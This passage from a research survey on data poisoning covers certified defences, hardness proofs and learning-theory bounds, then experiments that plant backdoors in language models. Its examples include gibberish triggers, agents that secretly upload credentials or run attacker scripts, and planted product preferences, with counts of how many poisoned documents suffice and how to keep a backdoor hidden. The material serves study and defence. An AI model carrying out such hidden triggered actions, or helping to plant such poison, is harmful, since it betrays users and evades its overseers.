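| MNIST, any insertion or deletion | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, any insertion or deletion | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| MNIST, changed labels only | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, any insertion or deletion | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any insertion or deletion | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
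| CIFAR-10, any insertion or deletion | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| CIFAR-10, changed labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model learns from about 20 digits and is wrong half the time, but the errors are spread over nine wrong answers, so the vote is usually right. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 lowers accuracy by 14.5 percentage points and also lowers the certified count, because the votes become closer. The best certified count on CIFAR-10 is nine, or 0.018% of the training set, compared with 0.85% on MNIST.

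If the attacker can change only labels, the models can share features learned from all the unlabelled pictures, and each model uses its own part of the training data only for the labels. This is why the results in the last row are much better, but it requires every picture to be trustworthy.

For all these figures, the attacker can choose a new set of planted examples for each test picture, so they don't imply that a single set of 510 planted digits would spoil the predictions for half of the MNIST test set.

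*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificates also cover backdoors, provided that the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. The models vote on a message containing a trigger as they do on any other input, and m insertions into the training data can change at most m of those votes.

Related methods divide the data differently. Bagging trains each model on a random sample, so one planted example can affect several models and the certificate holds only with high probability. Levine and Feizi report that bagging's median certificates were smaller than those of their own method on both datasets. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each example to several models in a fixed pattern. A planted example can affect several votes, but the attacker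 can't choose those votes individually, and some may already have been against the winning class.

### Certificates from added noise

Randomised smoothing makes a prediction stable by adding noise to the training data. In 2020 Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues used it to defend against changed labels. Levine and Feizi describe the method as equivalent to flipping each training label at random with a fixed probability, training a classifier on the result, and taking the majority vote over many repetitions.

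Suppose there are two possible labels, and each training label is randomly flipped with probability 40%. A "spam" label then stays "spam" 60% of the time, but if the attacker first changes it to "not spam", it ends up as "spam" only 40% of the time. The other labels are unaffected, so this one change can shift the share of classifiers that make any given prediction by at most 20 percentage points. A prediction made by 75% of the classifiers would therefore keep at least 55% and remain the majority.

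This much noise also obscures much of the correct information. Levine and Feizi report that the method was less than 60% accurate on MNIST and could not certify correct predictions for most digits against even 200 changed labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the majority prediction without training thousands of models.

Maurice Weber and colleagues instead added noise to the training pictures, which protects against small changes to every example. Levine and Feizi report that this method's largest certificate for a set of 13,007 digits allowed a total change of two pixels, measured as a single distance across the whole training set. It also requires training each classifier on a noisy copy of all the data.

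Noise can also help identify planted examples. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, then adds noise to each picture and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. The probabilities tend to change less for pictures with a trigger, because attackers design triggers to work reliably. The cutoff comes from a clean calibration set, which limits the rate of false alarms. The detection guarantee applies only to backdoors that meet a stated condition, and the preliminary model must already have learned the backdoor.

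Differential privacy was developed to protect personal data, but it also limits poisoning. In its simplest form, it requires a randomised training method under which replacing any one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^a, where a is the privacy level. Replacing m examples multiplies it by at most e^(am). With a = 0.1, a wrong answer that has a 10% chance on clean data stays below 50% for up to 16 replacements. With a = 2, a single replacement could raise it to 74%. Strong protection therefore needs a small a, which means more noise in training and usually lower accuracy. The guarantee applies to the probabilities before training, so it doesn't certify a prediction of a model that has already been trained.

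### Certifying ordinary training

Abstract Gradient Training trains a single model, as usual, and tracks how an attacker could change it at each training step. The attacker may alter up to m examples within set limits, remove m examples, or replace m examples with anything. For each weight, the method calculates an interval that contains every value the weight could have reached.

Suppose training uses batches of 1,000 examples, and every honest example in the first batch has a gradient of 0.2 for one weight. An attacker may replace ten examples. An arbitrary example could have an enormous gradient, so the training method clips every gradient to lie between −1 and 1. The batch average then lies between (990 × 0.2 − 10)/1,000 = 0.188 and (990 × 0.2 + 10)/1,000 = 0.208. With a step size of 0.1, the interval of possible values for the weight is 0.002 wide after one step. At the next step even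 the honest gradients are uncertain, because they depend on the weights, so the intervals usually keep widening.

The intervals are also wider than any real attack could make them. For each weight, the method assumes the worst ten replacements for that weight alone, though a real attacker has to use the same ten for every weight. Sosnin and colleagues measured this excess on a classifier with ten weights, 128 training examples and one changed label. The interval widths added up to 340, compared with 15.3 for an exact calculation. The interval method took about two seconds, and the exact one took 54 minutes.

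On MNIST with changed labels, Sosnin and colleagues computed their certificates in seconds, and they estimated that a partition vote with 3,000 models would take about 20 hours. The partition vote gave stronger certificates in every case they tested. Interval certificates are weak when there are many classes, and they improve with larger batches and shorter training.

The method has worked better for adjusting the last layers of an existing network. In a test on retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues retrained only the final layer, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a suspect source. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels in each batch could be false. But allowing an attacker to make tiny changes to the test scans pushed certified accuracy below 50%, even with no poisoned training data.

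These certificates apply to one training run, with a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples. Another random seed requires another calculation.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the excess width by writing the attack, all the training steps and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Some of the variables are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker changes a given example. The solver searches for damaging attacks while lowering a proven upper bound on the damage any attack can do. When the most damaging attack found reaches that bound, it is the worst possible attack and the certificate is exact. If time runs out first, the bound is still a valid certificate.

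So far this is practical only for very small problems. Every model in the paper is a single linear layer with at most ten inputs, trained on 80 to 320 examples. On an artificial set of 100 points, the solver proved its answer optimal within an hour only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. But on all these datasets, the earlier interval methods certified no predictions.

### Why exact answers are expensive

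*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that exact certification can be hard even for linear classifiers. The quantity to compute is the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives a chosen test input the label the attacker wants. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

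The proof starts from vertex cover, the known hard problem of choosing as few junctions in a road network as possible so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end. Each junction becomes a training example labelled −1, with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. Each road becomes an example labelled +1, with a 1 in the positions of its two junctions and in one extra position. The test input has a 1 only in the extra position, and the attacker wants it labelled −1.

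Suppose first that the classifier has no constant term b. The extra position must then have a negative weight. A road example can reach a score of zero or more only if one of its junctions has a positive weight, which requires the attacker to change that junction's label. Changing the road's own label instead would not reduce the number of changes, because either option takes one change. The attacker can therefore make the fewest changes by relabelling a smallest set of junctions that covers every road.

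The printed proof sketch overlooks the case where b is sufficiently negative, which would let a classifier meet all the conditions without any changed labels. Adding all-zero examples labelled +1, more of them than there are junctions, repairs the proof.

A proof about the worst case doesn't rule out useful bounds. Gupta and colleagues split the data into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the answers. The sum can't exceed the minimum number of changes needed for the whole dataset, because any successful set of changes must also succeed within each part. In a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, they found that changing only two labels was enough that a linear classifier could classify a particular 0 as a 4. Such a classifier exists, but the victim's training method wouldn't necessarily choose it.

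Partition voting also gives only a lower bound on the number of changes needed, but computing that bound requires just counting votes. It avoids the hard calculation by replacing the learning algorithm with one that is easy to certify.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on what any defence can achieve. N is the size of the training set, and n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets a particular input right with a fixed probability. They conjecture that an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce any learner to guessing on that input by inserting and removing on the order of N/n examples. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data, such as one that always answers "truck". If recognising a certain truck takes 500 clean photographs, a training set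 of 50,000 can tolerate about 100 poisoned ones.

The intuition is that a random sample of n examples from such a poisoned set would contain about one poisoned example. Wang and colleagues analysed three cases:

- **Unrelated items.** There are m inputs whose labels have nothing to do with one another. A learner needs about m examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input. In a set of N, that input occurs about N/m times, so the attacker can relabel all its copies.
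- **Known groups with unknown names.** The learner can already sort inputs into k groups and only has to match the groups to k labels. It needs about k examples, and the attacker can swap two labels by changing about N/k.
- **Bell-shaped classes.** Each of k classes is a cloud of points around an unknown centre, and the right answer is the nearest centre. Let Δ measure how distinguishable two such clouds are when their centres are as far apart as the difference between the input's distances to its two nearest centres. A learner needs at least about k/Δ examples, and changing about ΔN/k defeats any defence.

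The evidence from the third case is weaker, because k/Δ is only a lower bound on the number of clean examples needed. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, and an input between their centres is nearer to one by 0.1 standard deviations. Comparing class averages gets this input right 84% of the time with about 400 clean examples, so N/n is 0.25% of the data. But if N is large and the learner uses medians, the attacker has to change about 2% of the data. The gap grows as the input approaches the midpoint, so N/n seems to understate what a good defence can tolerate there. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the first two cases as rigorously proved.

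If the conjecture is right, partition voting is as good as any defence, up to a constant factor. When the N training examples are divided into N/n parts, each model gets n examples, just enough to be right more often than not, and the vote withstands a number of changes proportional to N/n. A learner that needs fewer examples therefore allows more parts and larger certificates.

Wang and colleagues tested this by adding automatically altered copies of the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half the data, and the certified counts roughly doubled. On a set of German traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the counts more than tripled.

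The conjecture concerns one input at a time, and the planted examples that cause an error on one input may not cause errors on others. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* therefore argues that adding up the effects of such attacks would overestimate how much a single poisoned dataset can reduce a model's overall accuracy.

### When targeted poisoning leaves learning possible

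In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) studied when a learner can get most inputs right even if the attacker knows which input the learner will be tested on. Assuming that some rule in the class makes no errors on clean data, they proved that any class learnable without an attacker stays learnable, with certificates, if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set.

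The result builds on partition voting. Suppose the attacker can change up to the square root of the number of training examples, which is 100,000 for a dataset of 10 billion. The defender can split that dataset into a million parts of 10,000 examples each and train a model on each part. Even if every change affects two parts, the attacker can affect at most a fifth of the models. As the dataset grows, the number of parts and the size of each part increase, and the error tends to zero.

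This protection can fail completely if the attacker can change a fixed fraction of the data. Gao and colleagues proved that, for straight boundaries through the origin, such an attacker can raise the expected error to 100% on some distributions. In their experiments, convolutional networks had high accuracy on clean data but were more vulnerable to targeted attacks. Penalizing large weights did not help, which is consistent with the earlier finding that such penalties guard against small movements of the data.

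*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) works out the best possible error at a fixed poisoning rate η. When some rule in the class is perfect on clean data, this error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension. An attacker who only wants to raise the average error can force an error of order η, whatever d is.

The factor d arises because a targeted attacker can choose which training examples to corrupt after seeing the test input. Suppose ten kinds of rare message each make up 0.1% of the mail, and their labels are unrelated. With η = 0.1%, the attacker can falsify all the training examples of one kind. If the attacker must act before knowing the test message, only that 0.1% of mail is at risk, but an attacker who already knows the message can target whichever kind it belongs to, which puts all ten kinds, or 1% of mail, at risk.

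The learner that achieves this rate also certifies its predictions against roughly the attacker's full budget, for all but a share of about dη of the inputs. When even the best rule makes errors, Hanneke and colleagues guarantee an error of at most a constant times the best rule's error, plus a term proportional to dη. A learner that uses no randomness cannot avoid such a constant, because for every such learner there is a problem with only two candidate rules in which an attacker can make the learner's error at least twice the best rule's.

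### The size of certified models

The theorem behind partition voting holds for models of any size, but the experiments used small ones. Levine and Feizi trained up to 3,000 image networks, each in less than three minutes on one graphics processor. The largest network that Sosnin and colleagues certified with intervals predicts steering angles from road images. It has convolutional layers of four sizes, with 24 to 64 filters each, followed by three dense layers. The certificates cover only retraining the dense layers on labels that may be false.

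In their experiment closest to language modelling, they used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to turn film reviews into lists of numbers, then trained a small network to predict from these numbers whether a review was favourable. They used certificates for the small network to reduce the noise needed for private predictions. These certificates cover the reviews used to train the small network but not the web text used to train GPT-2.

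A partition vote could in principle certify each token that a language model produces. Since a few hundred planted documents can be enough for a backdoor, a useful certificate would have to cover at least that many. Even a unanimous vote needs about 500 models to withstand 250 insertions. If a corpus of a trillion tokens were divided among them, each would train on about 2 billion, and all 500 would have to run for every token generated. The certificate for a whole reply would be only as strong as the one for the token with the narrowest vote margin. The method would work worst for rare facts, because if only 100 documents in the corpus mention a fact, at least 400 of the 500 models will have trained on none of them.

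## Experiments that poison language models

Nobody has computed a useful certificate for a large language model, so researchers study poisoning in these models by experiment. They plant poisoned examples in a corpus, train a model on that corpus, and compare it with a model trained on clean data.

### A fixed share of the corpus

Early experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set this share, η, at 0.1%. They were the first to poison pretraining and then follow the effects through post-training. If an attacker does need a fixed share, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more data. At 0.1%, the attacker would have to plant 100 million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, and 10 billion in a corpus of 10 trillion.

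Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on 100 billion tokens each. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first on example answers and then on preference judgements. Each model had one of four planted behaviours. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was to prefer one product to its rival or to give the wrong answer to a factual comparison.

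All but one of these behaviours persisted through post-training. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest and appeared on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. The planted preferences also carried over to questions the models had not seen in training.

After safety training, the harmful compliance trigger did not consistently make answers less safe, though it still changed them, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of a full training run, may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern. This result is therefore poor evidence that safety training removes such backdoors.

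They then repeated the gibberish experiment at lower rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training. But every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant about a million planted tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data or plant a certain number of tokens.

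### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities held the number of planted documents fixed while the corpus grew, so the planted share fell. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They ran each combination with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents and three random seeds per case, for a total of 72 models.

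The poison was again meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

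The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. No attack with 100 documents succeeded. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attack required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, as was previously assumed, the largest model would have needed about 155,000 such documents.

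The earlier results are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect at the lowest rate they tried, 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens, but they did find one with a million tokens. The hundred documents that failed in the later experiment contained 168,000 tokens. The documents differed in length and content, so the comparison is rough, but in both cases the effect appeared somewhere between 100,000 and one million planted tokens.

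Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of planted examples, the attack had similar success rates across runs, even though the runs with lower shares had trained on far more clean text.

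The attack also needed more planted examples in total when many of them fell in the same batch, and so in the same update of the model. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack requires a certain number of successive updates on planted data. In another test, they trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of planted examples after about a quarter, a half and nearly all of its original training. Each time, the backdoor was strong after four batches, which hold about 4,100 examples, 16 times as many as 250. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one behaviour and one way of spreading the examples, but additional clean text did not offer much protection in any of these tests.

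### Fine-tuning runs

The same pattern held for models that had already finished pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger accompanied them. They varied the amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and this made little difference to the number of planted examples required. For a dataset of n examples that includes m planted ones, they fitted the formula

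attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m).

According to the formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 planted examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the number needed by about four. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same runs, so this one may be wrong far outside the range they tested.

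They found similar behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that they could fine-tune only through the company's public service. The attack that made the model switch to German passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, mattered much more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of planted examples required from 20 to 90.

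In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger sweep with a more elaborate behaviour. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as an agent, which carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The planted examples taught it to also upload the user's credentials, without mentioning it, when a certain condition was met. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of planted examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent showed this behaviour on at least 90% of requests that met the condition.

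No run with fewer than 750 planted examples met that standard, even when they made up almost half of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did. Success showed no steady trend as the planted share increased. This supports the finding that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold here, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama runs.

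Near the threshold, how well the backdoor worked depended on chance. In one case, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with training losses within 0.007 of one another, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. No one could have told from the training loss which runs had acquired the backdoor.

The share of planted examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When planted examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When planted examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 models misbehaved that rarely. Clean examples teach the model when not to misbehave, so even an attacker who controls all the data has a reason to include many of them.

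It isn't clear why this threshold was near 1,000 when a few dozen examples were enough for the other fine-tuned models. The behaviour, the model, the training settings and the standard of success all differed, and in the GPT-3.5 runs the learning rate alone changed the number of examples needed more than fourfold. Pallakonda and colleagues tested one behaviour with one trigger, so their threshold may not apply to other agents.

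### What clean training removes

An attacker who poisons pretraining doesn't control the training that follows. Souly and colleagues took poisoned Pythia models that switched to German almost every time and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack's success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread. They tested only three patterns of spreading, which is too few to show which kind makes the attack last longest.

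Clean training also made one backdoor more precise. At first the model sometimes switched language after strings that resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon stopped most of these false activations, while the response to the real trigger faded gradually. A backdoor planted early in training could therefore be harder to discover by accident than a recent one.

Clean data had more effect in the Llama runs, where the attack's success rate fell almost to zero when all the planted examples came first and 100,000 clean ones followed. The attack worked best when the planted examples were mixed evenly through the data, which is also the most realistic case because attackers rarely choose the order of the training data.

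Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster still. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5 after 100 such examples, and almost to zero in Pythia after 250 updates. None of these examples contained the trigger, so a defender can weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but still has to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker planted.

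These tests used small models and simple behaviours, so they give limited evidence about whether backdoors persist. Souly and colleagues did not apply realistic post-training to their 72 models, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack that would survive it. They contrast their results with those of Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who found in 2024 that backdoors planted by fine-tuning, rather than through pretraining data, could survive safety training, particularly in larger models.

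### Survival in larger models

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a planted behaviour from pretraining to a working agent. The behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a script chosen by the attacker. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, with η = 0.1%. They then used clean post-training to teach the models to answer requests, prefer safe answers, and solve command-line tasks by trial and error with rewards.

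The behaviour survived all three steps, and success increased sharply with size:

| Model size | At least once in 32 tries | In a single try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the middle column because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Its figures are much higher than single-try rates. If a behaviour appeared independently in 2% of tries, it would appear at least once in 32 tries 48% of the time. The largest model ran the command in about half of its individual tries, which is still a very high rate for an action that can take over a user's machine.

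These figures are for the most successful combination of trigger and planted text, in which the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request. With a rare string as the trigger, success in 32 tries rose only from 2.1% to 10.5%. With another kind of planted text, the average never exceeded about 3% after post-training. Success also varied with the random seed, from 24% to 84% across the three middle-sized models in the most successful combination. Success clearly rose with model size for that combination, but the choice of trigger and text changed the result at least as much as the sevenfold increase in size did.

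Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Clean models never produced the attacker's command, and without the trigger, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries.

Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate, using a single seed, the largest model and the rare trigger. At 0.1%, the model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 20% of prompts. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4%. Those documents contain about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that were enough for a reliable gibberish backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model. A backdoor that triggers a harmful action and has to survive post-training seems to need much more planted text than one that only produces gibberish.

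Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend for another behaviour. They planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. For each of three pairs of rivals, they took 20 pairs of answers absent from the training data and measured how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice.

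At η = 0.1%, poisoning raised this preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. Clean fine-tuning on chat and safety examples then reduced the effect to 7.4 points in the smallest model (about 40% of the original effect) and 2.6 points in the largest (under 15%). In the two largest models, the remaining effects are so small, and based on so few questions, that a difference of a point or two between them means little. The decline from the smallest models to the largest is more convincing, because it appeared with all three forms of planted text that Graf and colleagues tried.

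Their results before fine-tuning also bear on whether the number of planted tokens matters or only their share. At a fixed rate of 0.001%, poisoning raised the preference by 3.0 points in the smallest model and by 11.2 points in the largest, which was trained on 20 times as many planted tokens. One would expect this if the number matters, though the larger model may also have learned more from each example.

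### Why the trends could differ

The four pretraining experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Parameters | Tokens read | Planted behaviour | Effect after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | 100 billion at every size | Four, with and without triggers | Three survive; no clear trend with size for most |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | 6 to 260 billion, mostly growing with size | Gibberish after a trigger | Not tested on these models |
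| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 100 billion at every size | Harmful command after a trigger | Stronger in larger models |
| Graf and colleagues | 0.065 to 1.3 billion | 2.6 to 52 billion, growing with size | Preference without a trigger | Weaker in larger models |

The trigger offers one possible explanation. Clean post-training data rarely contain it, so they provide little training signal to change how the model responds to it. A general preference shows in answers that ordinary chat examples can alter. The rapid success of the German-to-English training fits this explanation, because that training exercised the planted behaviour directly. But the explanation can't be complete, because Zhang and colleagues found that preferences without a trigger also survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while their backdoor for harmful compliance did not.

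The amount of data per parameter could also have steepened the rise that Hu and colleagues saw. Their smallest model was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and their largest on only 25. A small network trained on that much text may have less capacity to learn a rare association. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, the ratio stayed at about 40, so it can't explain the decline they saw. A shortage of planted text can't explain it either, because the amount rose from 2.6 million to 52 million tokens as the models grew.

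Post-training may have helped the planted command and hindered the planted company preferences. Given 32 tries at each prompt, the 4-billion-parameter agent models ran the attacker's command on 30% of prompts before post-training and on 92% after its first step. They had to learn to respond to requests with commands before the backdoor could work. The company preferences needed no new skill, so post-training only competed with what the model had learned. If larger models learn more from the same post-training examples, they would end up with a stronger planted command and a weaker planted preference. Nobody has tested this explanation. A direct test would plant both behaviours in the same models and give them the same post-training.

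Other studies of model size examine how easily models acquire a planted behaviour, rather than how long they keep it. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on data that linked a dialect to toxic answers, and found a stronger effect in the larger model. They also cite Dillon Bowen and colleagues, who found that a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden behaviours much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. A large model could acquire a behaviour from fewer examples and still lose it sooner in post-training.

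### Medical misinformation and random noise

False facts can do harm without a trigger, since anyone who asks about the subject may receive them. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount of false medical information could produce models that endanger patients.

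This attack resembles the planted preferences more than the backdoors, because the false claims compete with correct text in the corpus on the same subject. The attacker should have the most influence on subjects that honest writers seldom cover, as with rare words in the spam filter. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* proposes catching the resulting errors by checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease.

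Random corruption does little harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models with 124 million parameters on web text mixed with random tokens, which resemble the garbled pages that crawlers sometimes collect. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20% noise. Simple classifiers using the models' internal representations averaged 71.2% accuracy across four tasks when the corpus was clean and 71.3% when it contained 20% noise.

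Ru and colleagues explain this by assuming that no opening passage occurs in both the clean text and the noise. The best prediction after an ordinary English sentence is then the same whether or not the corpus contains noise. Training on the noise uses some effort and network capacity, but the model doesn't learn anything false about English from it. In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the trigger can follow ordinary text, and the planted examples always pair it with the same behaviour.

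A corpus with 20% noise has 125,000 times the contamination rate of the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored with 250 documents, so the contamination rate alone is a poor guide to the danger. Average loss can also mislead. When Ru and colleagues used 5% noise drawn from a narrow band of tokens, the model had a lower loss on clean text than with uniformly random noise, but one type of classifier was right only 69.8% of the time.

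### From small models to frontier models

The largest corpus in these pretraining experiments had 260 billion tokens, while frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on trillions. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000004% of the text. That corpus would be 38 times as large as the largest that Souly and colleagues used. Their corpora varied 43-fold in size, with no sign that more clean data protected the models. Relying on dilution for protection would be a mistake, but it is an extrapolation to say that the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant over another increase of that size. Theories of why so few examples suffice could strengthen the case for that extrapolation.

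Survival through post-training is more doubtful. No published experiment in this group combines a few hundred planted documents, a frontier-size model and a full course of commercial post-training. The closest is Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents, which used one seed and a model with 4 billion parameters, and had a success rate of 1.4%. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest model, based on a trend across three sizes. The planted preferences followed the opposite trend, so this may hold only for some behaviours. Hu and colleagues also point out that many developers now add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how well planted behaviour survives it.

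Experiments on small models can make poisoning look less or more effective than it would be in large ones. A backdoor may fail in a small model because the model is too weak to carry it out, as perhaps happened with harmful compliance, or succeed because the model had only light post-training. Repeating the experiments on larger models would help, but few groups outside the leading companies can afford to.

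Companies could measure the effect in their own models by planting harmless backdoors in large training runs at several rates and checking which ones still work at the end, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. A few thousand documents would be a negligible part of the training data, and the developer would know every trigger. The test would show how many examples it takes to backdoor a frontier model and how much of the effect post-training removes, at least for the behaviours the developer chose to plant.

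## Solvable models of poisoning

Experiments on language models show what happens at a few sizes and poisoning rates, but not why. Some researchers therefore study models simple enough to solve exactly. They choose a distribution for the clean data, a rule for planting poisoned examples and a very simple learner, and derive a formula for the damage. They check the formula by simulation and compare the curve it predicts with measurements on real networks. The simulation mostly tests the algebra, because it shares the formula's assumptions. The comparison with real networks is more informative, but a match doesn't establish the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce similar curves.

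### The quadratic law

Suppose a learner estimates an average by minimising the squared error. The clean numbers average 0, and an attacker plants 10s that make up a fraction η of the training data. The estimate becomes 10η, so the expected squared error on clean data rises by (10η)² = 100η². Reducing η from 1% to 0.1% therefore reduces the added error by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, proved that the same law holds whenever the losses are smooth, the poison comes from a fixed distribution, and the clean model sits at the bottom of a valley that curves upwards in every direction. A small share of poison moves the learned weights by about

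−η · H⁻¹g,

where H is the curvature of the clean loss and g is the average gradient on the poison minus the average gradient on the clean data. In the example H is 2 and g is −20, which gives a shift of 10η. Near the bottom of a valley, height grows with the square of the distance, so the loss on clean data grows as η².

This is much milder than the worst-case bounds, which grow in proportion to η. They differ because the theorem holds the poison fixed while its share shrinks. An attacker who cuts the share from 1% to 0.1% but plants the number 100 instead of 10 does as much harm as before.

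Halder and colleagues also trained language models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with planted chat examples whose answers were gibberish or French translations. They measured how much higher each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text was than that of a matching clean model. The increase roughly followed a power law, Cη^a, but the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and during training. Smooth problems of the kind in the theorem allow only whole-number powers, so at least one of its assumptions must fail in these runs.

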